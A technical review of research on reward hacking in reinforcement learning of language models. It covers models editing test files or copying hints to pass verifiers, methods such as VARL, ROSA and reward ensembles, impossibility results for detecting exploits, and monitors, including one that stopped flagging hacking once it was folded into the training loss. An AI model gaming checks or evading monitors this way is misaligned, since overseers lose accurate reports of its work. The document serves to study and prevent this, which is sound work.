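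### The two rules in the median task

Suppose that three criteria each score a program between 0 and 1:

- **Tests:** does the program pass the test file, as it stands when the program runs?
- **File:** has the program left the test file unchanged?
- **Resemblance:** how similar is the program to stored solutions, most of which sort the list?

A sorting program (mode A) scores 0.9 for resemblance and a splitting program (mode B) scores 0.2. The exploit (mode E) scores 0.6 because the edited test file comes with an ordinary-looking but buggy sort.

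| Rule | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three (maximum) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| All three (product) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tests and file only (product) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests and resemblance only (product) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under the "any" rule, one faulty criterion gives the exploit full credit. Requiring all three stops the exploit but also removes most of B's credit. The result in the last row is worse still, because the exploit scores three times as much as the legitimate alternative. An "all" rule works well only if it includes a condition that exploits fail and unusual correct solutions meet.

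Adding criteria makes an "any" rule accept more exploits and an "all" rule reject more correct solutions. Suppose five criteria each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. An "any" rule would accept 41% of exploits, while an "all" rule would accept only 0.001% but would also reject 41% of correct solutions.

A scheme can combine both rules. It might require every program to pass the tests and leave the test file unchanged, then accept those that match any known mode. Scoring by the best match to any component, as in the mixture example, was risky because it imposed no other condition.

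### Partial credit favours the easier criterion

Training makes an "any" rule riskier, because the policy moves towards whichever criterion is easiest to meet. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model with two rewards, one for correctness and one for something easier, such as brevity. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time. A worked answer is correct 91% of the time and brief 10%. Each approach is both correct and brief 10% of the time.

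| Rule | Short guess | Worked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Any (maximum) | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| All (product) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

They proved that the average GRPO update eventually makes the policy guess every time, even if it starts out more likely to give worked answers. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them, including the maximum and the sum. It doesn't cover the product, but in this example the product doesn't reward the worked answer more than the guess either.

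Their solution is to reward correctness and add credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. With Qwen3-4B, the chance that at least one of four answers was correct was 58.1% under this rule, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were summed. Answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The rule stops a model from exploiting the brevity reward, but it would still reward any exploit that passes the correctness check.

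The same problem arises when a judge scores responses against a checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. In one response, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

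The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also rewrites each group and adds conditions that void it, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's. One reason may be that the groups' scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

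### The cost of requiring everything

An "all" rule gives a model little to learn from when its responses rarely meet every condition. If a response meets each of four conditions half the time, independently, only one response in sixteen gets any reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that rewarding good behaviour only when the answer was correct stopped reward hacking, but warns that this rule blocks almost all learning if correct answers are very rare. This could hurt B while the model is still learning it, whereas an easy exploit would meet the correctness condition from the start.

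A veto avoids some of this drawback. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a set of detectors for known exploits. If any detector fires, the image loses any positive reward it earned from a model of human preferences. Avoiding the exploits earns nothing extra, so the detectors don't create a new reward to exploit. A veto is an "all" rule because an image keeps its positive reward only if no detector fires. It doesn't require a response to resemble earlier successes, so B would keep its credit, but it can't stop an exploit that no detector covers.

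### VARL

The most direct experiment on exploits multiplies a verifier's result by a measure of resemblance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call their method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward is

verifier result (0 or 1) × discriminator's probability that the output came from the demonstrations.

The discriminator learns alongside the policy, as in GAIL, but the only model outputs it trains on are those that pass the verifier.

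The researchers tested VARL on *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite its own test. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, and 10% were exploits. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these demonstrations and then continued training in several ways. With the verifier's reward alone, the exploit rate rose above 96%, whether the KL coefficient was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, the exploit rate ended near 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost matching a model trained on the true reward. Training on the discriminator's score alone produced few exploits but barely improved accuracy.

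The KL penalty's failure is unsurprising at these settings. If the fine-tuned model exploited the check only 1% of the time, switching entirely to exploits, in the same mix, would give a KL divergence of about 4.6. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.046, while the switch could raise the verifier's reward by as much as 0.8. Settling on one particular exploit would increase the penalty, but even a divergence ten times as large would make it only 0.46.

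Damani and colleagues' measure of true accuracy may have a loophole. They run the model's solution file against the original test file, but if they did not also restore the original target number, a model that changed the target would count as correct. Khalifa and colleagues' 3B model cheated this way. However, a model trained directly on this measure of accuracy scored only slightly higher than VARL, and it would probably have found such a loophole.

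### How common outputs lose reward

The discriminator's score depends on how common a kind of output is. If it makes up a share d of the demonstrations and a share m of the model's accepted outputs, an ideal discriminator gives it a score of

d ÷ (d + m).

With exploits in 10% of demonstrations, the scores are:

| Exploits among accepted outputs | Score for an exploit | Score for an honest solution |
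|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

An output that the model produces more often than it appears in the demonstrations is easier to recognise as the model's work, so it loses reward. Ordinary training tends to do the opposite, making the most common mode even more common. VARL would also protect B, because if 30% of demonstrations split the list, splitting would gain reward whenever it fell below 30% of the accepted programs.

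The same pressure occurs in story writing. When a model was trained only on a judge's preferences, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. A discriminator can easily detect this excess, and VARL's stories stayed closer to the human proportions.

On *Countdown-Code*, VARL's exploit rate rose briefly around step 30 before falling to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that exploits had to become common before the discriminator could identify them as the model's. The low pass rate of honest attempts early in training, about 20%, may also help explain the rise. Under the formula, when half of the accepted outputs are exploits, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13, while an exploit still earns 0.17. Exploits earn less than honest attempts only when they exceed about 61% of accepted outputs. This threshold falls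 to 21% once honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and to 10% if they always pass.

### Why the exploit rate fell below 10%

This makes the final result puzzling. With 60% of responses correct and 1% exploits, exploits make up only 1.6% of accepted outputs. An ideal discriminator would then score exploits well above honest solutions, which would raise the share of exploits again. The part of VARL's objective that measures resemblance to the demonstrations is also highest when the policy copies them exactly, including the 10% that are exploits. The paper doesn't explain why exploits ended up so rare, but its training details suggest several possible causes.

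The earlier burst of exploits may still have been affecting the discriminator. Half of the model outputs it trained on were recent, and the other half were sampled from everything accepted since training began. If exploits made up half of that sample and 1% of the recent outputs, they would make up about 26% of the model outputs used for training, and the discriminator would give an exploit 0.28. An honest attempt that passes 60% of the time would average 0.33, so cheating would still score lower even though the model had almost stopped doing it.

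The researchers also updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%. If it could identify the model's outputs by some other feature, it might have kept giving exploits low scores after they became rare.

The model's exploits may also have differed from o4-mini's. If the model always made the same edit to the test file, and that edit appeared in only 1% of demonstrations, the discriminator could recognise it long before exploits reached 10%.

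Finally, the run may have been too short for exploits to return. One pass through the 15,000 training problems took only about 117 steps. At an exploit rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no exploit, so training rarely has one to reinforce. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence that VARL removes exploits that appear in its demonstrations, though the evidence that it stops them from becoming dominant is much stronger.

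### When the demonstrations are mostly exploits

If exploits dominated the demonstrations, VARL would preserve them. About 96% of GPT-5 nano's accepted answers to the hardest train problems were lists of labels. If those answers were the demonstrations, a policy that always found a genuine rule would score only about 0.04, because its answers would be recognisable as the model's. A list would score close to 1. Damani and colleagues accept this dependence and claim only that VARL can discourage hacking when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour.

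A correct solution that nobody demonstrated could also be penalised, because an ideal discriminator would score it 0. The bug-fixing experiment comes close to showing this. Models trained only to pass the tests often rewrote whole functions, while human programmers made small edits. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and, as intended, kept the edits small, which is what programmers usually want. But the same pressure would discourage a correct rewrite, even one better than the original.

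### Multiplying, adding and choosing features

VARL multiplies its two scores, which worked much better than adding them on *Countdown-Code*. Suppose the discriminator gives a recognised exploit 0 and an honest attempt 0.5, and that the exploit always passes while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Adding the scores gives the exploit 1 and the honest attempt an average of 0.7, so the model earns more by cheating. Multiplying them gives the exploit 0 and the honest attempt an average of 0.1. In bug fixing the two methods performed about equally well, probably because making an edit slightly smaller also makes it look slightly more human, which raises the reward under either method.

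The discriminator can recognise an exploit only if its input contains evidence of one. On *Countdown-Code*, the researchers gave it both returned files but not the model's reasoning. Without the test file, it could not have seen many of the edits. Likewise, a discriminator that saw only the final code could not have detected the looked-up fixes in the SWE-bench Pro audit.

When the discriminator read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Training was more stable when the discriminator read short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. For code, a summary might remove irrelevant differences, but it might also remove the one line that reveals an exploit.

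### ROSA

VARL requires one response to meet two conditions. ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions) instead asks whether a group of responses contains something good under each of several possible reward functions. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for cases where the right reward is uncertain. They give each reward function Rₖ a probability αₖ, draw n responses from the policy and maximise the average value of

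Σₖ αₖ max(Rₖ(y₁), …, Rₖ(yₙ)).

For each reward function, only the best response in the group counts.

Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, and each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to all others. If the policy chooses function k's action with probability pₖ, the chance that a group of n contains it is 1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. Each increase in pₖ adds less to this chance than the one before, so the best policy gives each action probability 1/m. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues proved this for every n ≥ 2, and also for other ways of scoring the group in which each extra success adds something, but less than the last.

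If A, B and E each had their own reward function, ROSA would therefore give the exploit a third of the probability. Unequal weights change the result. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, their formula gives:

| Responses per group | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

A larger group can include more responses that only an unlikely reward function favours. This helps if that function is the right one, but it also reserves probability for an exploit if the function is faulty.

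ROSA does not favour keeping an exploit when an honest solution satisfies every reward function. Suppose a sound check accepts only A and B, while an equally likely faulty check accepts A, B and E. A policy that never uses E gets full scores from both, so adding E can only lower its score. But the pressure to remove the last exploits is tiny when responses are scored in groups. An exploit rate of 10% lowers the expected score by 0.05 if the policy produces one response at a time, and by only 0.000000005 with groups of eight. This is because the sound check gives a group 0 only if all eight responses are exploits.

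This suggests putting essential conditions inside every reward function. One of the experiments did so with four functions, each assigned a different range of answer lengths. Each function rewarded a mathematical answer only if it was correct and within that range. The trained model produced answers in all four ranges and was as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way.

### ROSA with unreliable judges

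Two further experiments tested ROSA on imperfect rewards. The simpler one used six reward functions, weighted between 10% and 30%, that often gave their highest scores to different actions. Ordinary training settled on the top-scoring actions of the most heavily weighted functions, while ROSA covered those of all six, roughly in proportion to the weights. If one of the functions with a 10% weight had been faulty, ROSA would have kept about 10% of its probability on that function's exploit.

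In the other experiment, eight judges scored a 2-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems. Each judge accepted only answers that matched its own target, and only six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, depending on the setup. ROSA was more robust to incorrect targets than ordinary training and two pessimistic methods. One of those methods used the minimum of the eight scores, and the other used their mean minus their standard deviation.

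Those two methods were at a severe disadvantage. An answer can't match two different targets, so the minimum was 0 for every answer whenever the judges disagreed. The other method subtracted the standard deviation from the mean. With three correct judges, a correct answer had a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so it scored −0.11. An answer that matched no judge scored 0, so the method discouraged correct answers.

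The judges' errors may also have been easier to resist than a real exploit. Learning a wrong target for one problem helps little on the next unless the errors follow a pattern, whereas editing the test file works on every problem. The experiment is good evidence that ROSA can learn when only a minority of judges are sound, but much weaker evidence that it resists an exploit that some judges consistently reward.

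### Pessimistic reward ensembles

Pessimistic scoring works better when the judges are meant to measure the same thing. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. They compared the mean of the five scores with the minimum, and with the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The minimum is an "all" rule because a response scores well only if every model rates it highly. This blocks an exploit if at least one model doesn't overrate it.

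A much larger reward model represented true preferences. When the best of up to 12,500 responses was selected, taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement both prevented the decline in true quality that over-optimisation usually causes. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also required a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

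The following scores show how five reward models might rate B and two versions of E:

| Program | Five scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| E, fooling four members | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| E, fooling all five | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Taking the minimum score corrects the ranking when one member gives the exploit a low score. When none does, the minimum widens the exploit's lead over B, because the members disagree about B, which lowers its score, but not about the exploit. A penalty for disagreement would do the same.

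### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that real reward models share such errors. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. When used to choose among several summaries, ensembles whose members had different pretraining picked summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

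But even the diverse ensembles didn't prevent five kinds of reward hacking. For example, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured quality and became shorter and vaguer when it measured factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models make the same mistakes. They also found that taking the minimum score worked slightly worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

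Later work has found the same limit with language models as judges. The number of judges in a panel can be much larger than the number of independent opinions. For J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. Requiring unanimous approval would not help on those items. The earlier figure of 0.001% for five criteria holds only if their errors are independent. If the five always made the same mistakes, an "all" rule would accept 10% of exploits, the same as a single criterion.

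*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee that ensembles reduce reward hacking if their members are unbiased, but notes that reward models built from the same base model may share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators improved at first, but then its accuracy on school-level word problems fell while its reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

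Cleverer ways of combining the scores may not help much. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each word problem. The chosen answer was correct 10.8% of the time when ranked by the judges' minimum score and 10.0% when ranked by their mean score, a difference well within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

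Afrin and Shihab also proved more generally that detecting an error shared by all the judges requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors, because the scores alone can't reveal it. For example, if every judge rates a program that edits its tests two points too high, the scores are the same as if the program were really two points better and the judges rated it accurately.

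## Telling an exploit from an unusual correct solution

Judges that share an error can't reveal it through their scores, and a single verifier has the same limitation. Moya and colleagues proved this for RLVR in three forms. They imagine an observer who has the complete record of a training run: every prompt, response and verifier decision, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. Without further information about correctness, the observer can't guarantee to:

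- detect whether the model is producing exploits at all
- identify which accepted responses are exploits
- make exploits less common without making correct responses less common too.

### Two tasks with the same record

The proofs rely on swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit". Suppose two people set the median-finding task with the same test file. One wants a working function, so A (sorting) and B (splitting) are correct and E (editing the tests) is the exploit. The other is running a security exercise to see whether a model can break into the test file, so E is correct and A and B are the exploits. The verifier accepts all three in both cases.

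Both people start training from the same model with the same random seed. The two runs produce the same first response, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. The models are still identical after the update, so the same thing happens at every later step. Any program that reads only the record must therefore give the same result for both runs.

If the program labels an accepted response as an exploit, the label is correct for one run and wrong for the other. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because the error probabilities for the two runs add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help either, since both runs contain them.

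If a third person is happy with any of the three modes, none of them is an exploit, but the run produces the same record as a run with exploits. So if an alarm based on that record goes off in 80% of runs with exploits, it also goes off in 80% of runs without them.

Control fails for a similar reason. The first person needs E to become rarer without lowering the combined probability of A and B, while the second needs A and B to become rarer without lowering the probability of E. A method that uses only the record makes the same changes for both people, so it must fail at least one of them.

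### What the results cover

The results apply to every penalty that depends only on the policy and the verifier. A KL penalty keeps the exploit rate within √(K/2) of its value under the reference policy, where K is the KL divergence. With K at 0.02, the exploit rate can move by at most 10 percentage points, but this limits decreases as much as increases.

A penalty that holds accepted responses at their original odds can do harm when those odds give too much weight to an exploit. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct response and an exploit 50% each, and the model has since moved to 80% and 20%. The penalty would push the exploit back towards 50%.

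Moya and colleagues also simulated a penalty on the size of the reward gradient and judged the same runs under both labellings. Without the penalty, training made exploits rarer and correct responses more common throughout the run under the first labelling, but never under the second. With the strongest penalty, the first labelling no longer benefited, and the second benefited less than a quarter of the time. Adjusting the penalty changed which person it suited, but the researchers could not tell from the record which person they were working for.

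The theorems assume a fixed set of prompts and a fixed pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct response. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses doesn't avoid the problem, because it only adds labellings that fit the record. The theorems don't cover adding tests during training, since new tests can add information.

More importantly, the theorems only rule out guarantees that hold for every possible labelling, so some monitors may still work on some tasks. Anyone who knows that the task is to find a median can dismiss the security exercise. But that knowledge comes from outside the record, as must anything else that distinguishes B from E. Fitting a mixture to the accepted programs might isolate E perfectly, but the fitted components would be the same whichever labelling was right.

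### Short lists and a few trusted examples

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a similar problem in statistics, where most of the data may be bad. A fraction α of the points come from the distribution of interest, and the rest could be anything, including points an adversary chose. If α is one half, the bad data could be an exact copy of the good data, only shifted, and no method could tell which half was real.

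List-decodable learning allows the learner to return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. This works because bad data points that resemble the good ones barely change the answer, while those that differ greatly form a separate group, which the learner can treat as another candidate.

Only about 4% of GPT-5 nano's accepted answers to the hardest train problems were genuine rules, so the fraction of good data, α, is 0.04. A learner that had to name one typical answer would probably choose the lists of labels. A list of around 1/α candidates is enough to estimate the centre of a cluster, up to a constant factor, so about 25 candidates would include one near the genuine rules.

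A small amount of trusted data can then be enough to identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. The number of verified examples needed to choose among m candidates grows only with log m, so a handful may be enough for 25 candidates. Collecting them can still take a lot of work. Someone checking nano's accepted answers at random would need 25 checks on average to find each genuine rule, and about 125 to find five.

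This is a good argument for keeping several modes for now. A scheme that keeps only the largest mode would discard the genuine rules before anyone had checked them, and later checks of the remaining data couldn't recover them. But the guarantee is only that one of the 25 candidates on the list is accurate, which is no reason to reward them all.

The coding example also differs from the standard problem because it has two good modes, and verified examples of A don't establish that B is correct. If the verified examples are a random sample of correct programs, one in three of which uses B, it takes eight examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one that uses B. A scheme that deleted every mode not represented in the first three verified examples would delete B about 30% of the time.

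### More accurate lists

The candidates on a short list can be inaccurate. Charikar and colleagues guarantee an estimate of the centre to within about σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the good data. When α is 0.04, that is five standard deviations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the median example, A and B are only four standard deviations apart, so an estimate of one could fall on the other.

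Later methods reduced the error to about √(log(1/α)) when the good data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, which is 1.8 for this α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that the error can be as small as desired if the list is long enough. For an error of ε, the required length is

L = exp(C log²(1/α) ÷ ε²),

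where C is a constant. They also proved that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. The length doesn't depend on the number of features, and the number of trusted examples needed to choose from the list is proportional to log L ÷ ε².

With α at 0.04, ε at 0.5 and all constants set to 1, 166 trusted examples would be enough to choose among the candidates on the list. Estimating the centre from trusted examples alone would take about 4,100 if each had 1,024 features. But the list would have about 10¹⁸ candidates, so the computation is far from practical at these values.

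This extra accuracy matters most when an exploit closely resembles an honest solution. A rough list is enough to separate test-editing from sorting if the two are ten standard deviations apart in the features, but it may not separate a correct sort from one that fails only on lists of even length.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use trusted checks during training rather than afterwards. An audit shows whether one accepted response is really correct, which rules out every labelling inconsistent with the result. The simplest correction uses the audited exploits to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of an exploit, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

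This can also suppress correct responses, because they share parameters with the exploits. The projected audit correction avoids the problem by removing the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of the probability of acceptance. The correction is

−λ(h − (g·h ÷ |g|²) g),

where λ sets its strength. It is at right angles to g, so it doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, so any probability that the correction takes from exploits must go to correct responses.

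Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 0.5). The gradient for correct responses is g − h = (1, −0.5). Moving against h lowers the exploit probability at a rate of 1.25, but also lowers the correct probability at a rate of 0.75. The projected correction, (0, −0.5), lowers the exploit probability at a rate of only 0.25, but raises the correct probability at the same rate.

Moya and colleagues proved that exploits become rarer and correct responses more common if the audits cover all the exploits and the correction is stronger than the push towards exploits from the verifier's reward. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited exploits point in roughly the same direction as the rest. The guarantee also requires the verifier to accept every correct response. If it rejects some, the correction could reduce exploits while those correct responses disappear even faster.

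They tested the correction on the digit task where copying a hint passes the check. Each run sampled 320 responses, and the table gives average results on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
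| | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses made a large difference and took only 72 audits per run on average. The projection made little difference to the final result, but it helped earlier in training. With full auditing, the projected version reached 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the unprojected version.

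The task also suited auditing. Exploits made up 56% of accepted responses at the start, so 72 random audits of the starting model would have found about 40. The same audits would have found about seven if exploits had made up 10%, and probably one or none at 1.2%. Almost all the exploits presumably copied the hint, so the audited exploits were a good guide to the others. A model with two unrelated ways of cheating might be harder to correct.

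In the experiment, any accepted response could be selected for auditing. Moya and colleagues also ran simulations in which a fixed part of the accepted set was never audited, and the correction worked poorly when the audited part was small. Auditing only programs that look suspicious could have the same weakness, because training could shift towards exploits that look ordinary.

### How many audits it takes

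If exploits make up a share q of accepted responses, the chance that n randomly audited responses include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q), which is roughly 3 ÷ q when q is small.

| Exploit share | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.2% | 249 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 10% row corresponds to mode E in the median task, and the 1.2% row corresponds to the contamination rate in the *Countdown-Code* demonstrations. An auditor who checked 29 of those demonstrations would have had about a 70% chance of finding no contaminated ones.

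Finding an exploit takes fewer audits if only accepted responses are sampled, because every exploit passes the verifier. When the model passes 20% of the time, E makes up only 2% of all responses, and finding one would take 149 audits of randomly chosen responses, compared with 29 audits of accepted ones.

Clusters could reduce the number of audits much further. If a scheme had sorted the accepted programs perfectly into A, B and E, three audits would be enough to classify all three modes, however rare the exploit was. This depends on the clusters being pure. If the features didn't capture the edit to the test file and E ended up in the same cluster as A, exploits would make up one-seventh of that cluster. A 95% chance of finding one would then take 20 audits, not much better than the 29 that random sampling needs.

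Labelling a whole cluster from one audit makes the errors larger. If the program audited from the mixed cluster is correct (an 86% chance), the scheme also approves the exploits. If it is an exploit (a 14% chance), the scheme also rejects the standard sorting algorithm. A sensible procedure would audit several programs from each cluster and split any cluster with mixed results.

### Gradient fingerprints

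Several research groups have tried to find clusters that are pure enough for this. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the gradient that would make a response more likely, as Huang and colleagues did to define strategies. They calculate it for small sets of added parameters in five of the model's layers, then compress it to 1,024 numbers. They expect a model that exploits a hint to compute its answer differently from one that solves the problem, even if the written reasoning looks much the same.

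The method sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, which requires 32 labels in total, and decides which cluster contains the exploits. The method then scores every other response by its distance from the two centres.

In the mathematics and coding tasks, the researchers hid the correct answer in the prompt, for example as a problem ID. To identify exploits, they replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one. If a response was correct with the right answer hidden in the prompt but failed with the wrong one, it had relied on the hidden answer. A third task used multiple-choice logic questions, where the exploit was to guess.

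On the coding and logic tasks, the fingerprints scored about 80% on F1, which combines the proportion of exploits that a method catches with the proportion of its alarms that are right. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic.

But the clusters were far from pure. On code, the language model judged 94–100% of the inspected responses in the "honest" cluster to be honest, whereas the test with the wrong hint indicated that only 55–59% of the cluster was. The researchers say the judge tends to overestimate honesty. The inspected responses, which were those nearest the centre, may also have been more honest than the rest. An error-free auditor who checked six random members of such a cluster would have about a 95% chance of finding an exploit.

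The other cluster was much less mixed, with about 9% honest responses, so a scheme could discard it and lose few honest responses. But rewarding the "honest" cluster as a legitimate mode would also reward many exploits.

The method also works less well when one kind of response is rare or when responses form more than two clusters. On mathematics, its F1 score fell once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. On the logic task, a third cluster appeared later in training and the two-cluster fit got worse. Both problems would matter if an exploit mode made up 10% of a reference that also contained several honest modes.

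Imperfect clusters can still improve training. Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before exploits became dominant, used the fingerprints to filter the model's accepted responses and fine-tuned it on the rest. Accuracy without help from the hint rose from 30.5% to 37.1% on mathematics and from 19.6% to 23.3% on code. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen accepted responses gave 32.0% and 15.9%. Models trained without the loophole reached 48.4% and 36.5%, so filtering recovered only part of the loss.

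### Preparing a monitor in advance

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found clusters of internal states without using labels. The clusters were useful for interpreting a model's behaviour, but they didn't test the clusters as a detector. Their detector uses labels and is based on representational effective theory, which compresses a model's internal states into a short summary at each token and trains each summary to predict the next summary. They also train one number in the summary to indicate reward hacking.

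The labels come from synthetic examples, written by a separate language model, in which a programmer implements an exploit, considers one but solves the problem honestly, or never considers one. The researchers ran this text through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that rarely hacked, and trained the monitor on its internal states. They then applied the monitor, without further training, to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

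The monitor transferred very well. It scored a token from a hacking passage above one from ordinary text 99.5% of the time. Of 553 complete responses, it flagged every hacked one and 14 others, ten of which contained passages about exploits in their reasoning.

Although the monitor needed no examples from the trained model, someone had to anticipate the exploits. The coding environment had three known vulnerabilities, and the synthetic text covered the same three. The test therefore doesn't show whether the monitor would recognise a fourth kind of exploit, or whether it would mistake an unusual honest solution like B for an exploit.

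Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor during training, in two ways. Taking reward away from flagged responses kept hacking near zero for 720 steps, and the monitor still flagged nearly all known hacking responses afterwards. Adding the monitor's score to the training loss changed the internal states that the monitor reads, so by step 720 it no longer flagged known hacking responses.

### Comparing responses within a group

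An exploit may also be easier to recognise when it is compared with other attempts at a task. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with 517 synthetic coding conversations that human engineers had checked, of which 249 were free of exploits. They gave language models either one conversation at a time or a group of up to ten, and asked them to find the exploits.

GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. Although the paper calls this score the detection rate, it is the average of the F1 scores for exploits and honest conversations. Exploits and honest conversations are almost equally common in the dataset, so random guessing would score about 50% on single conversations. GPT-5.2 therefore did no better than guessing on single conversations and only moderately better on groups.

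The models found exploits more easily when most of the group was honest. This suggests that they detect exploits partly by picking the odd one out, which would also put B at risk. In a group from GPT-5 nano's hardest train problems, the odd one out would usually be the genuine rule. Models also did worse on exploits that depend on the meaning of the code than on those visible in its form, whereas humans did well on both.

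### A loop that named its own clusters

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tried to automate most of the labelling. They started with records of AI agents carrying out command-line tasks. Each record had three yes/no labels: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its instructions had told it to hack. They trained a small network to place records with similar labels close together, then grouped the records into clusters. A language model named each cluster, and the names became extra labels for another round of training.

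The loop collapsed, and the agreement between its clusters and actual hacking was only 0.054, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The cluster names reflected the wording of the naming prompt. The result is from one small system, but it illustrates a general risk that further rounds can reinforce a mistake as easily as correct it if nobody checks the names against real outcomes.

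Belenky and colleagues then dropped the loop and trained on the three original labels alone, using 5,689 records. A simple classifier on top of the network caught 83% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of other records. This is a good result for a 14-million-parameter network trained on a laptop, but it required thousands of labels.

### Where the extra information came from

None of these results contradicts the impossibility theorems, because each method used information about correctness that the verifier's record doesn't contain.

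| Method | Information beyond the verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints | 32 responses labelled by a language model | F1 of about 80% on code and logic |
| Representational effective theory | Labelled synthetic text about three known exploits | Ranked hacking tokens above others 99.5% of the time |
| Comparison within groups | A language model's general knowledge and a definition of reward hacking | Average F1 of 63% |
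| Belenky and colleagues' classifier | 5,689 labelled records | Caught 83% of hacks with 5% false alarms |

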